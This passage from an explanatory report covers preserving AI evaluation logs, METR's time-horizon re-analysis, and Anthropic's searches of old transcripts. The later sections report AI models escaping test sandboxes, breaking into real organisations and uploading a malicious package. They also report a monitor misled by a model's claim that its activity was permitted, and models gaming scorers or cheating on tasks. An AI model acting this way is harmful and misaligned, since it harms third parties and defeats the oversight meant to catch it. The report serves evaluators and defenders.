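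For this reason, freezing suits a change of conditions, such as a longer time limit, better than a correction to the scoring. Both time limits in the MLE-Bench example are legitimate, and a series can continue under either. When the scorer has counted failures as successes, it is better to correct it and backfill as many older models as possible. If only one older model is still available, the team can run it on both versions and publish both scores. The difference shows how much the correction changed that model's score, but readers can't subtract the same amount from other models' scores, because some models may have used the shortcuts more than others.

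## What a run log records and what it omits

A later team can tell which version of a task an old run used only if somebody kept the run log. Inspect writes a log for every task it runs, even when the run crashes or the tester stops it. By default, it saves the log in a folder called "logs" on the machine that ran the test, so the only copy may be on one engineer's laptop.

### The fields of an Inspect log

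A log has a header for the whole run and a separate record for each attempt. These are the main fields in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*:

| Field | What Inspect records |
|---|---|
| Status | "started", "success", "cancelled" or "error" |
| Task | Name, version, source file and arguments, including defaults that the tester didn't set |
| Model | Name, generation settings such as temperature, and any models in other roles, such as grader |
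| Limits and repeats | Maximum messages, tokens, turns, time and cost per attempt; number of attempts per item |
| Code revision | Address of the code repository, the commit, and whether the folder held uncommitted changes |
| Packages | Version numbers of software used in the run |
| Results | Metrics, and how many attempts Inspect planned and completed |
| Use and timing | Tokens for each model, start and end times |
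| Samples | For each attempt: input, target, conversation, events, output, scores, errors, tokens and times |

An Inspect log can have the status "success" even if the model did badly or some attempts didn't finish. A tester can set Inspect to continue when an attempt fails with an error. After a crash, the tester can also have Inspect record the unfinished attempts as errors and mark the log as a success.

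Each attempt's record contains the conversation and a more detailed chronological list of events, such as model calls, tool calls and scoring. A score can include the answer the scorer extracted and an explanation, as well as the mark.

By default, Inspect saves the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. For many providers it also saves an ID for every request, so a team can ask the provider about a particular one. This helps only while the provider still has a record of it.

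### Why there are two file formats

Inspect can save a log as a .json or an .eval file. A .json file is plain text that most programming languages can read. An .eval file, now the default, is a compressed archive of the same data. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, it is typically an eighth of the size, and a program can open one attempt without loading the others. Logs can reach several gigabytes, but Inspect's viewer can be slow to load .json files above 50 MB.

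Agent logs grow quickly because a scaffold usually sends the model the whole conversation with every call. Suppose each call adds two messages, the model's reply and the result of its command. The first call sends 1 message, the second 3, the third 5, and so on. After *n* calls, a log that stores every request in full contains *n*² messages. A 50-call attempt produces a conversation of about 100 messages, but its log would contain 2,500.

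Since April 2026, Inspect has stored each repeated message only once and used a stronger compression method. UK AISI reports that these two changes together made logs about ten times smaller for typical agent tests such as Cybench, and that logs of longer tasks shrink much more.

One command converts logs between the two formats, and another prints either format as plain text. A team that converts its logs should keep the originals, because until October 2026 one mode of the conversion command dropped the error message from a failed run's log.

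### Five questions about one log

The log below is invented and heavily abridged. It covers the task in which a model searches a test machine for a hidden string, FLAG{blue-kettle}.

```
status:     success
created:    21 September 2026, 10:02
task:       find_string, version 2 (in metadata: 2-B)
model:      provider/model-name, temperature 0.7
config:     10 attempts, message limit 30, continue on error
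changes:    10:20, message limit 30 -> 40
            author: dana; reason: none
revision:   commit 3f9a1c7, uncommitted changes: yes
packages:   inspect_ai 0.3.266
results:    10 planned, 9 completed, accuracy 0.667

attempt 2:  incorrect, no answer
            stopped by message limit (30)
            last command: list /home/guest/old
            output: notes.txt
            fallback: provider/older-model, 2 calls
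attempt 4:  error: container is not running
attempt 9:  correct, message limit 40
            answer: 300 lines copied from all the
            text files on the machine
```

The header gives the name of the model the team tested, but the name doesn't identify the checkpoint. In attempt 2, an older model answered two of the calls, so that attempt is not a clean test of either model.

The task version is 2-B, but the folder contained uncommitted changes, and Inspect records only that they existed. They could be anything from a stray text file to a rewritten prompt. The newcomer can compare the prompt in the transcript with the one in commit 3f9a1c7 to see whether it was changed, but this won't show whether someone changed the scorer. Older logs contain less about the code. According to the UK AI Security Institute's changelog, Inspect began recording whether there were uncommitted changes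 in October 2025, the version of the package that supplies the task in January 2026, and that package's commit in June 2026.

The run started with a limit of 30 messages, and Dana raised it to 40 after 18 minutes. Inspect applies such a change to both running and new attempts. Attempt 2 had already ended, so the accuracy of 0.667 combines attempts made under different limits. A newcomer who read only the starting settings would miss this. Since late August 2026, each attempt's record has also included the message and time limits in force, so the newcomer can separate the two groups.

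Attempts 2 and 4 failed for different reasons. Attempt 4 ended when the container stopped, so it provides no evidence about the model. Inspect excluded it from the accuracy, which is 6 out of 9. Counting it as a failure would have made the accuracy 6 out of 10. In attempt 2, the model ran out of messages just after finding the right file, so this failure is weak evidence that it can't do the task. The newcomer should also check whether any failed attempts were refusals.

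To check the scorer, she has to read successes as well as failures. In attempt 9, the model submitted the text of every file on the machine without identifying the flag, and the scorer accepted this because the text contained the flag. If she counts that attempt as a failure, the accuracy falls to 5 out of 9, or 0.556. She should also search the failed attempts for the flag, in case the model found it and the scorer rejected the answer for a trivial reason.

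### Correcting scores and re-scoring

If only attempt 9's score is wrong, she can edit it and enter her name and a reason. Inspect keeps the original value, recalculates the accuracy and adds the edit to the attempt's events. She can also mark attempt 4 as invalid and give a reason. If the run belongs to an eval set, a group of tasks that Inspect manages together, Inspect will repeat the invalid attempt the next time she runs the set.

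This history includes only edits made with the dedicated editing functions. A short Python script can change any field of a log and overwrite the original without recording who made the change or why. To show that a log is unaltered, a team therefore needs its own protected copy.

Re-scoring is a better choice when many scores share a fault. A tester could write a scorer that accepts only the flag and apply it to the saved answers, which takes almost no compute for a simple text comparison. Inspect can also import scores from a file and match them to the right attempts, so biologists could mark free-text answers outside Inspect and a team could add their marks to the log later.

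A new result may differ from the old one because Inspect has changed, even if the scorer's settings are the same. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute corrected how the built-in scorers read a grader's verdict. When a grader ended with a letter that its instructions didn't offer, Inspect sometimes used a letter from earlier in the grader's reasoning. It now leaves such answers unscored. The institute warns that re-scoring old logs may change the scores and the number of scored answers. A team comparing two models should therefore re-score both sets of answers with the same release of Inspect.

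Re-scoring is also a security risk because it can run code named in the log, so UK AISI advises teams to re-score only logs they trust.

### Reading many logs

Opening logs one at a time is impractical for a team that has inherited hundreds. Inspect's Python library can turn a folder of logs into a table of runs or of attempts. The team could keep only the runs with N = 2, then count for each model how many attempts ended in an error, reached a limit or used a fallback model. It should check a few rows against the original logs, because the conversion can introduce errors. Until August 2026, the library converted the text "false" in a true-or-false column to true.

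A table can show that an attempt failed after 40 messages, but not what the model did in them. Inspect Scout, a separate tool for analysing transcripts, works directly on Inspect logs. Its users write code, called scanners, that examines a transcript and returns a result. For the test above, a scanner could list every attempt in which the flag appeared in a command's output but the model never submitted it. Scanners can also use a language model to judge a transcript, and their results can include references to particular messages, so a person can check the evidence without reading the whole attempt.

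A team can run scanners on each log in an eval set as it arrives, or search old logs to answer a new question, as Anthropic did when it checked its old runs for internet access. Scanners that rely on a language model read text that the tested model wrote, and that text could contain instructions that mislead the scanner. Because of this risk, the UK AI Security Institute changed Inspect's commands for monitoring live runs, which since August 2026 have left out the agent's text by default. Scanners also miss things when nothing has misled them, so a team should read some transcripts that the scanner did not flag.

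### Gaps and decay

Many models reason in text before they answer, but providers don't always return that text, so the log can't always include it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's changelog, the reasoning returned by all Anthropic models after Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a summary. Some models return an empty one. Since October 2025, Inspect has by default received the reasoning from OpenAI's models in encrypted form. Inspect can send it back so that the model can continue its work, but the tester can't read it. Inspect also requests a readable summary, which some accounts can't get. In attempt 2, a successor might see that the model searched the wrong folders for 25 messages but have no way to find out why.

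Long command outputs can also be incomplete, because Inspect shortens a tool's result if it exceeds a set length.

Other gaps come from settings. Inspect normally keeps images in the log, but a tester can turn this off to save space, and nobody can then restore them from the log. If a biology question asked about a photograph, a later tester would have the answer but not the photograph. Testers can also turn off the detailed records of attempts, which rules out re-scoring. Defaults have changed too. Between late February and late April 2026, Inspect by default saved raw requests only for calls that failed.

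The transcript may not contain the programs an agent wrote or the files it stole, and Inspect normally deletes the sandbox that holds them when the task ends. A scorer that needs files the agent produced, as CyberGym's does, can't run again once they are gone. Test authors can prevent this by copying important files out of the sandbox or saving their contents in the log's "store" field, which holds the state at the end of the attempt.

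Retries also leave gaps in the log. If an attempt fails with an error and Inspect retries it, the log keeps the error but only the events after the failed attempt's last call to the model. If a model had broken into four of five machines when its container crashed, and then did badly on the retry, the log would contain little trace of the better performance.

A crash can also damage the file, but since July 2026 Inspect has written local logs in a way that prevents a crash or a full disk from corrupting them. Before a fix on 28 October 2026, some truncated logs opened as if they were empty, so a successor could have concluded that nobody had run any attempts. Inspect keeps a temporary database during a run and can often rebuild a crashed log from it, but somebody has to do this while the database still exists.

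The most troubling faults leave a log that looks complete. Until 25 October 2026, if an agent edited a message during a run, the earlier record of that message could change too, so the log could misstate what the model had received or written. Three days later the institute fixed a fault that let an agent's commands go unrecorded in the transcript. The changelog doesn't record how often either fault occurred. The faults probably make no difference to most scores, but a team searching old transcripts for a single forbidden command can't treat its absence as proof that the agent never ran it.

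Even an intact log may not open in some versions of the software. Versions of Scout before 0.4.22 don't support the compact format that Inspect introduced in April 2026. In September the institute fixed an error that stopped Inspect from reading compressed logs after a change in Python. In October it fixed another error that made some valid logs fail to open, sometimes with a message that they were corrupt. A team that can't open a log may therefore want to try a newer or older release of Inspect before giving up on the file.

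Finally, Inspect can record that someone changed a limit without recording why. Edits to scores, invalid attempts and changes during a run all have an optional field for a reason, and Dana left hers empty. Inspect has no dedicated field for the reasons behind choices made before the run, such as the original limit of 30 or the wording of the prompt. Testers who think of it can write those reasons in the log's free-form metadata.

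### What to store beside the log

A successor needs at least these items in addition to the working copy of the log:

| Item | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| A read-only copy of the original log, with a checksum | Has anybody changed the record since the run? |
| The task code, including uncommitted changes | What exactly did the team run? |
| Container images and a full list of installed packages | Can the test run again? |
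| Sandbox files on which the score depends | Did the attack work, and would a better scorer agree? |
| The release of Inspect that wrote the log | Can anyone still open it? |
| The developer's name for the checkpoint, and a list of active safeguards | Which model was this, and what was blocking it? |
| A list that matches logs to published scores | Which run produced the figure in the report? |
| A short note on decisions | Why these limits, this prompt and these items? |

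A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the file does. A log's checksum should be kept where people who can edit the log can't reach it, or they could replace both.

The task code is necessary even if nobody plans to run the test again. If a task defines its own metric, Inspect won't recalculate the result after a score edit until someone loads the code for that metric. The settings file that Inspect can export from a log doesn't replace the code, because it contains the task's name and settings but not the task itself.

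The list of published scores is easy to make and can save a successor a lot of work. When someone retries a failed run, Inspect creates a second log and keeps the first. After corrections and re-scoring, a folder may hold half a dozen files for one test, several marked "success" with different accuracies.

Teams should check old logs for secrets before passing them on. Until June 2026, Inspect logged the address of the code repository, including any password or access token in that address. Logs also contain the test's questions and answers, so they need the same protection as the test.

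Software can produce every item except the note on decisions, which the person who ran the test has to write while she still remembers. Dana would need a few minutes to write the note for the invented run. She raised the limit because the model had found the right file in attempt 2 when it ran out of messages. The uncommitted change corrected a spelling mistake in the test's installation instructions. The container in attempt 4 ran out of memory, and she didn't repeat the attempt because the deadline was that afternoon.

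## What happened when old tests were re-run on new software

A re-run on new software can produce a different score even if a team has kept its code and logs in good order. METR dealt with this in January 2026, when it moved its best-known test from Vivaria, a harness it had built in 2023, to Inspect. It changed many of the tasks at the same time and named the new version Time Horizon 1.1. It also ran a few models on both harnesses with both sets of tasks, so readers can partly separate the effect of the new software from that of the new tasks.

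The test measures autonomy, or how much a model can do without human help. It doesn't measure misuse, although some of its tasks involve cybersecurity. Most of the others involve software engineering or machine learning.

### The 50% time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs for the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

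To find the lengths, METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If it has no usable human time, it relies on an estimate. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the model's success rates:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the horizon, and β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the chance is one half. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task.

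The curve hides a lot of variation. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon of a little over two hours therefore depended heavily on which tasks of that length were in the suite.

### Two changes at once

The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Of the updated tasks, 27 had only a new definition, 13 had only a new estimate of human time, and 13 had both. Only 102 of the 228 tasks were unchanged.

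METR removed or changed tasks mainly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or models could easily cheat on them. The additions raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Recent models had solved so many of the shorter tasks that METR needed longer ones to find the models' limits. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. However, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

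OpenAI's model o3 is one of three models that METR ran in all four combinations of suite and harness. The table gives its horizon in minutes, with the confidence interval in brackets:

| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old suite (170 tasks) | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) |
| New suite (228 tasks) | 116 (72–192) | 119 (73–201) |

Switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered o3's horizon by 16 minutes on the old suite but raised it by 3 minutes on the new one. Switching to the new suite raised the horizon by 22 minutes on Vivaria and 41 minutes on Inspect. The old suite on Vivaria gave 94 minutes, so if the two effects were additive, the new suite on Inspect would have given 94 − 16 + 22 = 100 minutes. It gave 119. Combining the percentage changes instead would have given 96 minutes.

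One reason is that a harness affects whether the model succeeds at particular tasks, and how far the horizon then moves depends on how long those tasks are and what else is in the suite. METR had removed or redefined 55 of the old tasks, possibly including some on which o3 did better under Vivaria. Chance also plays a part, because a model can succeed at a task in one set of runs and fail in the next.

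The size of the harness effect therefore depends on the order in which a reader makes the two changes. Changing the harness first gives a loss of 16 minutes, while changing it last gives a gain of 3. METR concludes that the harness accounts for a relatively small share of the changes in its estimates. The results on the new suite support this well, but those on the old suite are less clear:

| Horizon in minutes, old suite | Vivaria | Inspect |
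|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) |
| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) |

For each model, the estimate from one harness lies inside the interval from the other, but this doesn't show that the harnesses are equivalent. The intervals mostly reflect how much a horizon might have differed if METR had chosen different tasks. Both harnesses ran the same tasks, so that uncertainty is largely irrelevant to the difference between them. Comparing the harnesses one task at a time is a more sensitive method.

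### The paired t-test

The paired t-test applies the paired comparison from the MLE-Bench example to two harnesses instead of two models. For each task, the tester subtracts the model's success rate on Inspect from its rate on Vivaria. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

t = d̄ / (s / √n)

where d̄ is the average of these differences, s is their standard deviation and n is the number of tasks. With 170 tasks, a value of t above about 2 or below about −2 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

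An invented example with six tasks shows why the pairing matters:

| Task | Vivaria | Inspect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The average difference is 0.1 and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.063, so t = 0.1 / (0.063 / √6), or about 3.9. This is significant even though having only six tasks raises the threshold to about 2.6. If the tester treated the two columns as unrelated sets of scores, the standard error would be 0.21 and t would be only 0.5, because the tasks differ so much in difficulty.

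METR could run the test because it had stored the model's score on every task under both harnesses. A successor with only the two averages, 53% and 43%, could not calculate the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences. Two published horizons would be even less useful, because each comes from a fitted curve.

METR applied the test to each of the five models on the old suite. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria. The other three showed no significant difference, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose horizon was 34% longer on Inspect. A model's horizon can therefore change a lot without good evidence that the model did better or worse on average.

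METR's explanation is that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, and that Vivaria's scaffold "for some reason" got slightly better performance from them. So the move to Inspect changed the elicitation as well as the software that ran the tasks. METR did not identify which part of the scaffold made the difference, which would have required porting Vivaria's prompts and control loop to Inspect and changing them one at a time.

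METR also compared Vivaria and Inspect on each task across the five models. Vivaria gave the higher average on 51 tasks and Inspect on 31, an imbalance that METR thinks GPT-4o and o3 probably caused. Only three tasks showed a significant difference, which could happen by chance in so many comparisons. METR found no systematic pattern in the tasks with the largest differences.

### The models left behind

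METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the old version. METR says some of the others were no longer publicly available. Others, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed major changes to the scaffold, which relies on models being able to call tools. METR also skipped models that had been far behind the best of their time, because they were unlikely to change the trend. It does not report how many models fell into each group, so it is unclear how many were left out only because they were unavailable.

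METR ran GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew them, but it did so on Vivaria. Its long-term trend line, which starts in 2019, therefore combines results from three different set-ups:

| Models | Tasks | Software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 | Old | Not re-run; old estimates kept |
| GPT-4-32k-0314, o1-preview | New | Vivaria |
| The other 12 re-estimated models | New | Inspect |

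Nobody outside OpenAI can fill in the missing combination for the two models in the middle row unless OpenAI makes those models available again. METR disclosed the mixture in a footnote. Without that footnote, a later team would probably have assumed that every new estimate came from Inspect.

If GPT-4-32k-0314, the model in the early run, is the one METR's results list as GPT-4 0314, its horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 with Vivaria in use both times. In that case, the change of harness can't have caused the fall, so it must come from the tasks, chance or some change to the set-up within Vivaria.

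Backfilling (running older models on the current version) also takes time, even when the models are still available. According to METR's description of its current process, one model takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks. Staff first use a small, separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold, and they fix spurious failures. After the main runs, software and people look for attempts in which the model cheated, and several reviewers decide whether to change those scores. When an old model is re-run, people have to make all these judgements again, possibly with different reviewers, and the code doesn't record how strict the earlier judgements were.

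METR did this work in stages. Its January post has no new estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, first measured in November 2025, but METR's update log lists the model again on 3 February 2026. A team can postpone a re-run like this only while the model remains available.

### A steeper trend

The new version lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for recent ones. These are some of the changes that METR published, in minutes:

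| Model | Change | Old version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | −35% | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 1106 | −57% | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| o3 | +29% | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | +55% | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11% | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as GPT-4 0314's in the old version and 61 times as long in the new one, though neither model had changed. Combining GPT-4's score from the old version with GPT-5's from the new one would give a ratio of 40, which matches neither version.

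METR summarises progress as a doubling time, the number of days the best models' horizon takes to double. For models released since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days (129–211) in the old version to 131 (107–161) in the new one, which raises the horizon's yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. The estimate for the period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but both versions use the same old estimates for the earliest models.

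The new figure of 131 days lies just inside the old confidence interval. METR warns that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share many tasks. It thinks the added tasks probably cover a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The two trends also use somewhat different sets of models. METR considers the new suite better overall but accepts that it measures a slightly different quantity.

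The relation between task length and difficulty may partly explain the 57% fall in GPT-4 1106's time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, allowing the relation between the time a task takes humans and its difficulty for AI to curve. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Both GPT-4 estimates fall in this range, where a few extra successes or failures can shift a horizon by several minutes. The fall may therefore reflect a fairly small change in how often the model succeeded.

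### A correction without new runs

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected its results again, this time without running any model. METR's note of 20 March explains that the mistake was in how it fitted the curves. The correct procedure chooses h and β for each model to maximise

L = Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

summed over all the tasks. S is the model's observed success rate on a task, and p is the rate that the curve predicts. The weight w is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, so that a large group of similar tasks doesn't dominate.

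METR had instead maximised 10 × L − β². The β² term penalises steep curves (a technique called regularisation), and it made every curve too shallow. Most of the suite's tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, and a flatter curve through those successes reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon was too long. For weak models, it was too short. METR replaced the 10 with 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible, and recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%.

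The mistake also made the curves too shallow, which generally lowered the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. The 80% horizon equals h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, so it is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 but a sixteenth if β is 0.5.

METR needed only the saved success rates, the task lengths and the list of task families to make the correction, so it could also correct the curves for retired models, including GPT-4 0314 and o1-preview. If METR had kept only the published horizons, it would have had to run the models again. The January figures above, including the doubling times, predate the correction.

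The same records let METR check how much other choices mattered. Most of these checks had the largest effect on Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours and was close to the limit of the suite:

- METR tried other reasonable curves, and these lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.
- METR left out the 34 tasks that were publicly available, and the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models changed by only 5–10%.
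- METR treated every task estimated at more than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%.
- METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, and its horizon fell to 9 hours.

The last result seems counterintuitive because a better record produced a lower horizon. The curve predicts that a strong model will pass almost every very short task. A few unexpected failures on these tasks make the curve shallower, which pushes the 50% point towards longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper, with its 50% point at a shorter task length.

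To explain the result for public tasks, METR favours the view that a small number of tasks can have a large effect on one model's horizon. The tasks that mattered most were a handful of optimisation problems, a type of work at which Opus 4.6 seems to do well generally. The model might also have seen the public tasks in training, but Anthropic denied training on them when METR asked, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the ones that mattered most.

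Recalculating results cannot make up for missing tasks. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it contained few that Opus 4.6 failed. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for that model and notes that its apparent leap ahead of earlier models could be a statistical artefact. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

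### Later revisions and outside checks

METR changed the tasks again in November 2026, in an update published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some of the new tasks are much longer and some require judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. To compare an older model on these tasks, a team has to run it again and, in some cases, have people judge the results.

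METR publishes its analysis code and data, so outsiders can test its calculations. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, looked at the human times, which METR's calculation treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. The source is a blog post and an AI wrote almost all of its code, so the figures need checking, which anyone can do with the published data.

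ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the long tasks would appear to take less time than an average professional would need, and the doubling time could change. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check this. METR may well have it, but a team that had never recorded who attempted which task could not reconstruct that information from the scores.

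### What carries over to misuse tests

The effect of changing the harness varied between test suites. Inspect lowered o3's time horizon by 17% on one suite and raised it by 3% on another, so nobody can use these results to convert a score from an old cyber or biology test into its equivalent on Inspect. Time horizon is also a poor measure for a set of virology questions, which normally has no range of human completion times.

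METR's method applies more widely than its results. An institute that wants to replace its harness can first run a few models on both the old and new harnesses, using unchanged tasks. It should include old and new models, because METR's results differed between models. It can then change the tasks and repeat the comparison. The paired test works for any suite that scores each item, including multiple-choice questions.

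A smaller suite makes small differences harder to detect. If the differences between harnesses have a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval around the average difference is about ±3 percentage points with 170 tasks and about ±7 with the 38 working challenges of the invented cyber test.

A small difference in scores can also matter more in a misuse test, because a developer may use the result to decide which safeguards a model needs, whereas METR mainly uses its results to follow a trend over years. If the developer's rule is to add safeguards once a model solves half the challenges, a model that solves 20 of 38 on the old harness and 18 on the new one would get them only under the old harness. The higher score is usually the safer guide, provided the successes are genuine, because it shows what the model can do with better elicitation.

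Safeguards complicate re-runs of misuse tests more than re-runs of METR's mostly harmless software tasks. A company may have added filters to an old model since the first test, and an outside tester who uses the public service would then see more refusals. When the tester compares scores challenge by challenge, a group of them might drop to zero together. The transcripts would show whether the model had failed or a filter had blocked it.

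Retiring a model affects outside testers more than its developer, which can keep the model's files and run it privately. An institute without that access has to run the model on the new tasks before the company withdraws it, as METR did with o1-preview. Ideally it would use both the old and new harnesses, to avoid another mixed set of results.

Keeping test items secret is not a good reason to discard or withhold all of their individual scores. About 85% of METR's tasks are private, yet it publishes the data behind its estimates. A biosecurity team could number its questions and release each model's result by question number without revealing the text. Outsiders could then recalculate the averages and run a paired statistical test, although they couldn't judge whether the questions were any good.

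## What searches of old transcripts found

METR could correct its time horizons from saved scores, but finding out what a model did during a test requires the transcripts. Anthropic searched its old transcripts twice in 2026. The second search was wider and followed the discovery that the first had missed an incident.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cyber tests for runs in which a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found the six runs out of 141,006 (about one in 23,500) in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

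The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April. Four runs by Claude Opus 4.7 hit the same company, while Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model caused one incident each. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The public software registry PyPI had caught part of one incident when it automatically removed a malicious package that Mythos 5 had uploaded. Some of these intrusions might never have come to light if Anthropic did not generally keep the transcripts of its benchmark runs.

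### The run that the July search missed

The July search covered only runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it relied on an AI agent for the search. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published on 9 September 2026, explains that the agent's search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling files for METR. They scanned it and found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system.

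The July search therefore did not cover enough runs. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs, but that figure does not show how many it should have searched. The January run took place in the same contractor's test environment as the others, and its model reached the internet by the same route as the internal research model. A list of every run in that environment would probably have included the January run.

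An index for this purpose could look like this (both runs are invented):

| Run | Date | Checkpoint | Environment | Internet: planned | Internet: tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0417 | 14 January | early-2 | partner-network-3 | No | Yes |
| 0962 | 3 June | final | partner-network-3 | No | Not checked |

The last two columns need to be separate. If Anthropic had selected runs by the planned setting, it would have excluded all of its incidents, because they happened in tests that were meant to be offline. The harness could fill in the last column by trying to contact an outside address from each machine before the model starts.

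The January incident also shows the harm of reading transcripts late. If someone had read that transcript within a few weeks, Anthropic could have closed the connection before the incidents that began in April. The affected third party could also have changed its passwords sooner, but it learned of the break-in at least six months afterwards. Anthropic accepts that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem earlier. It has since built a classifier that detects unexpected internet access during a run, can block the model's actions and alerts a person, according to Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks*. Anthropic also requires outside evaluators to monitor models continuously.

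### Searching 481 million transcripts

After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. They included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, as well as many non-cyber evaluations, training exercises and the logs of subagents, the helper agents to which a model delegates work. Nobody can read that many transcripts, and having a capable model read them all would be expensive, so Anthropic worked in two stages:

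```
481,000,000 transcripts
      |
      |  filter: signs of internet access, such as
      |  public IP addresses and web addresses
      v
  9,200,000 flagged   (9.2 / 481 = 1.9%, or 1 in 52)
      |
      |  Claude reviews each flagged transcript
      v
  the four known incidents, and no others of
  similar or worse severity
```

Flagging many harmless transcripts was acceptable, because the review would clear them. For example, a web address may appear in a program's documentation without the model having visited it. Missing a transcript is a worse mistake, because nothing later in the process corrects it. The filter also depends on complete records. If a harness shortens long command outputs, as Inspect does, the missing part could contain the only public address in the run. The filter could also miss a model that misbehaved inside a properly sealed environment, because the transcript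 might contain no public address.

Finding the four known incidents again was a useful but weak check of the search. A search that catches only 60% of such incidents would still find all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). The test also wasn't blind, because Anthropic knew what the incidents looked like when it designed the search.

Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts helps little with events this rare. If staff read 3,000 of the remaining 472 million and found no incident, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval would still be about 1 in 1,000, or about 472,000 transcripts with incidents. A better check is to plant altered copies of known incidents, with different names and addresses, and count how many the search finds.

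The text of a transcript can also mislead a model that reviews it. Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors, built on Claude Opus 4.8, on the July incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that the environment was simulated and the activity permitted. The monitor flagged about half when Anthropic removed that reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results.

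Removing the reasoning isn't always better, though. The monitor caught the internal research model's incident mainly because the model's reasoning described the harm. A team that uses a language model to search old transcripts, for instance through Inspect Scout, would benefit from searching both with and without the reasoning.

### How the conclusion changed

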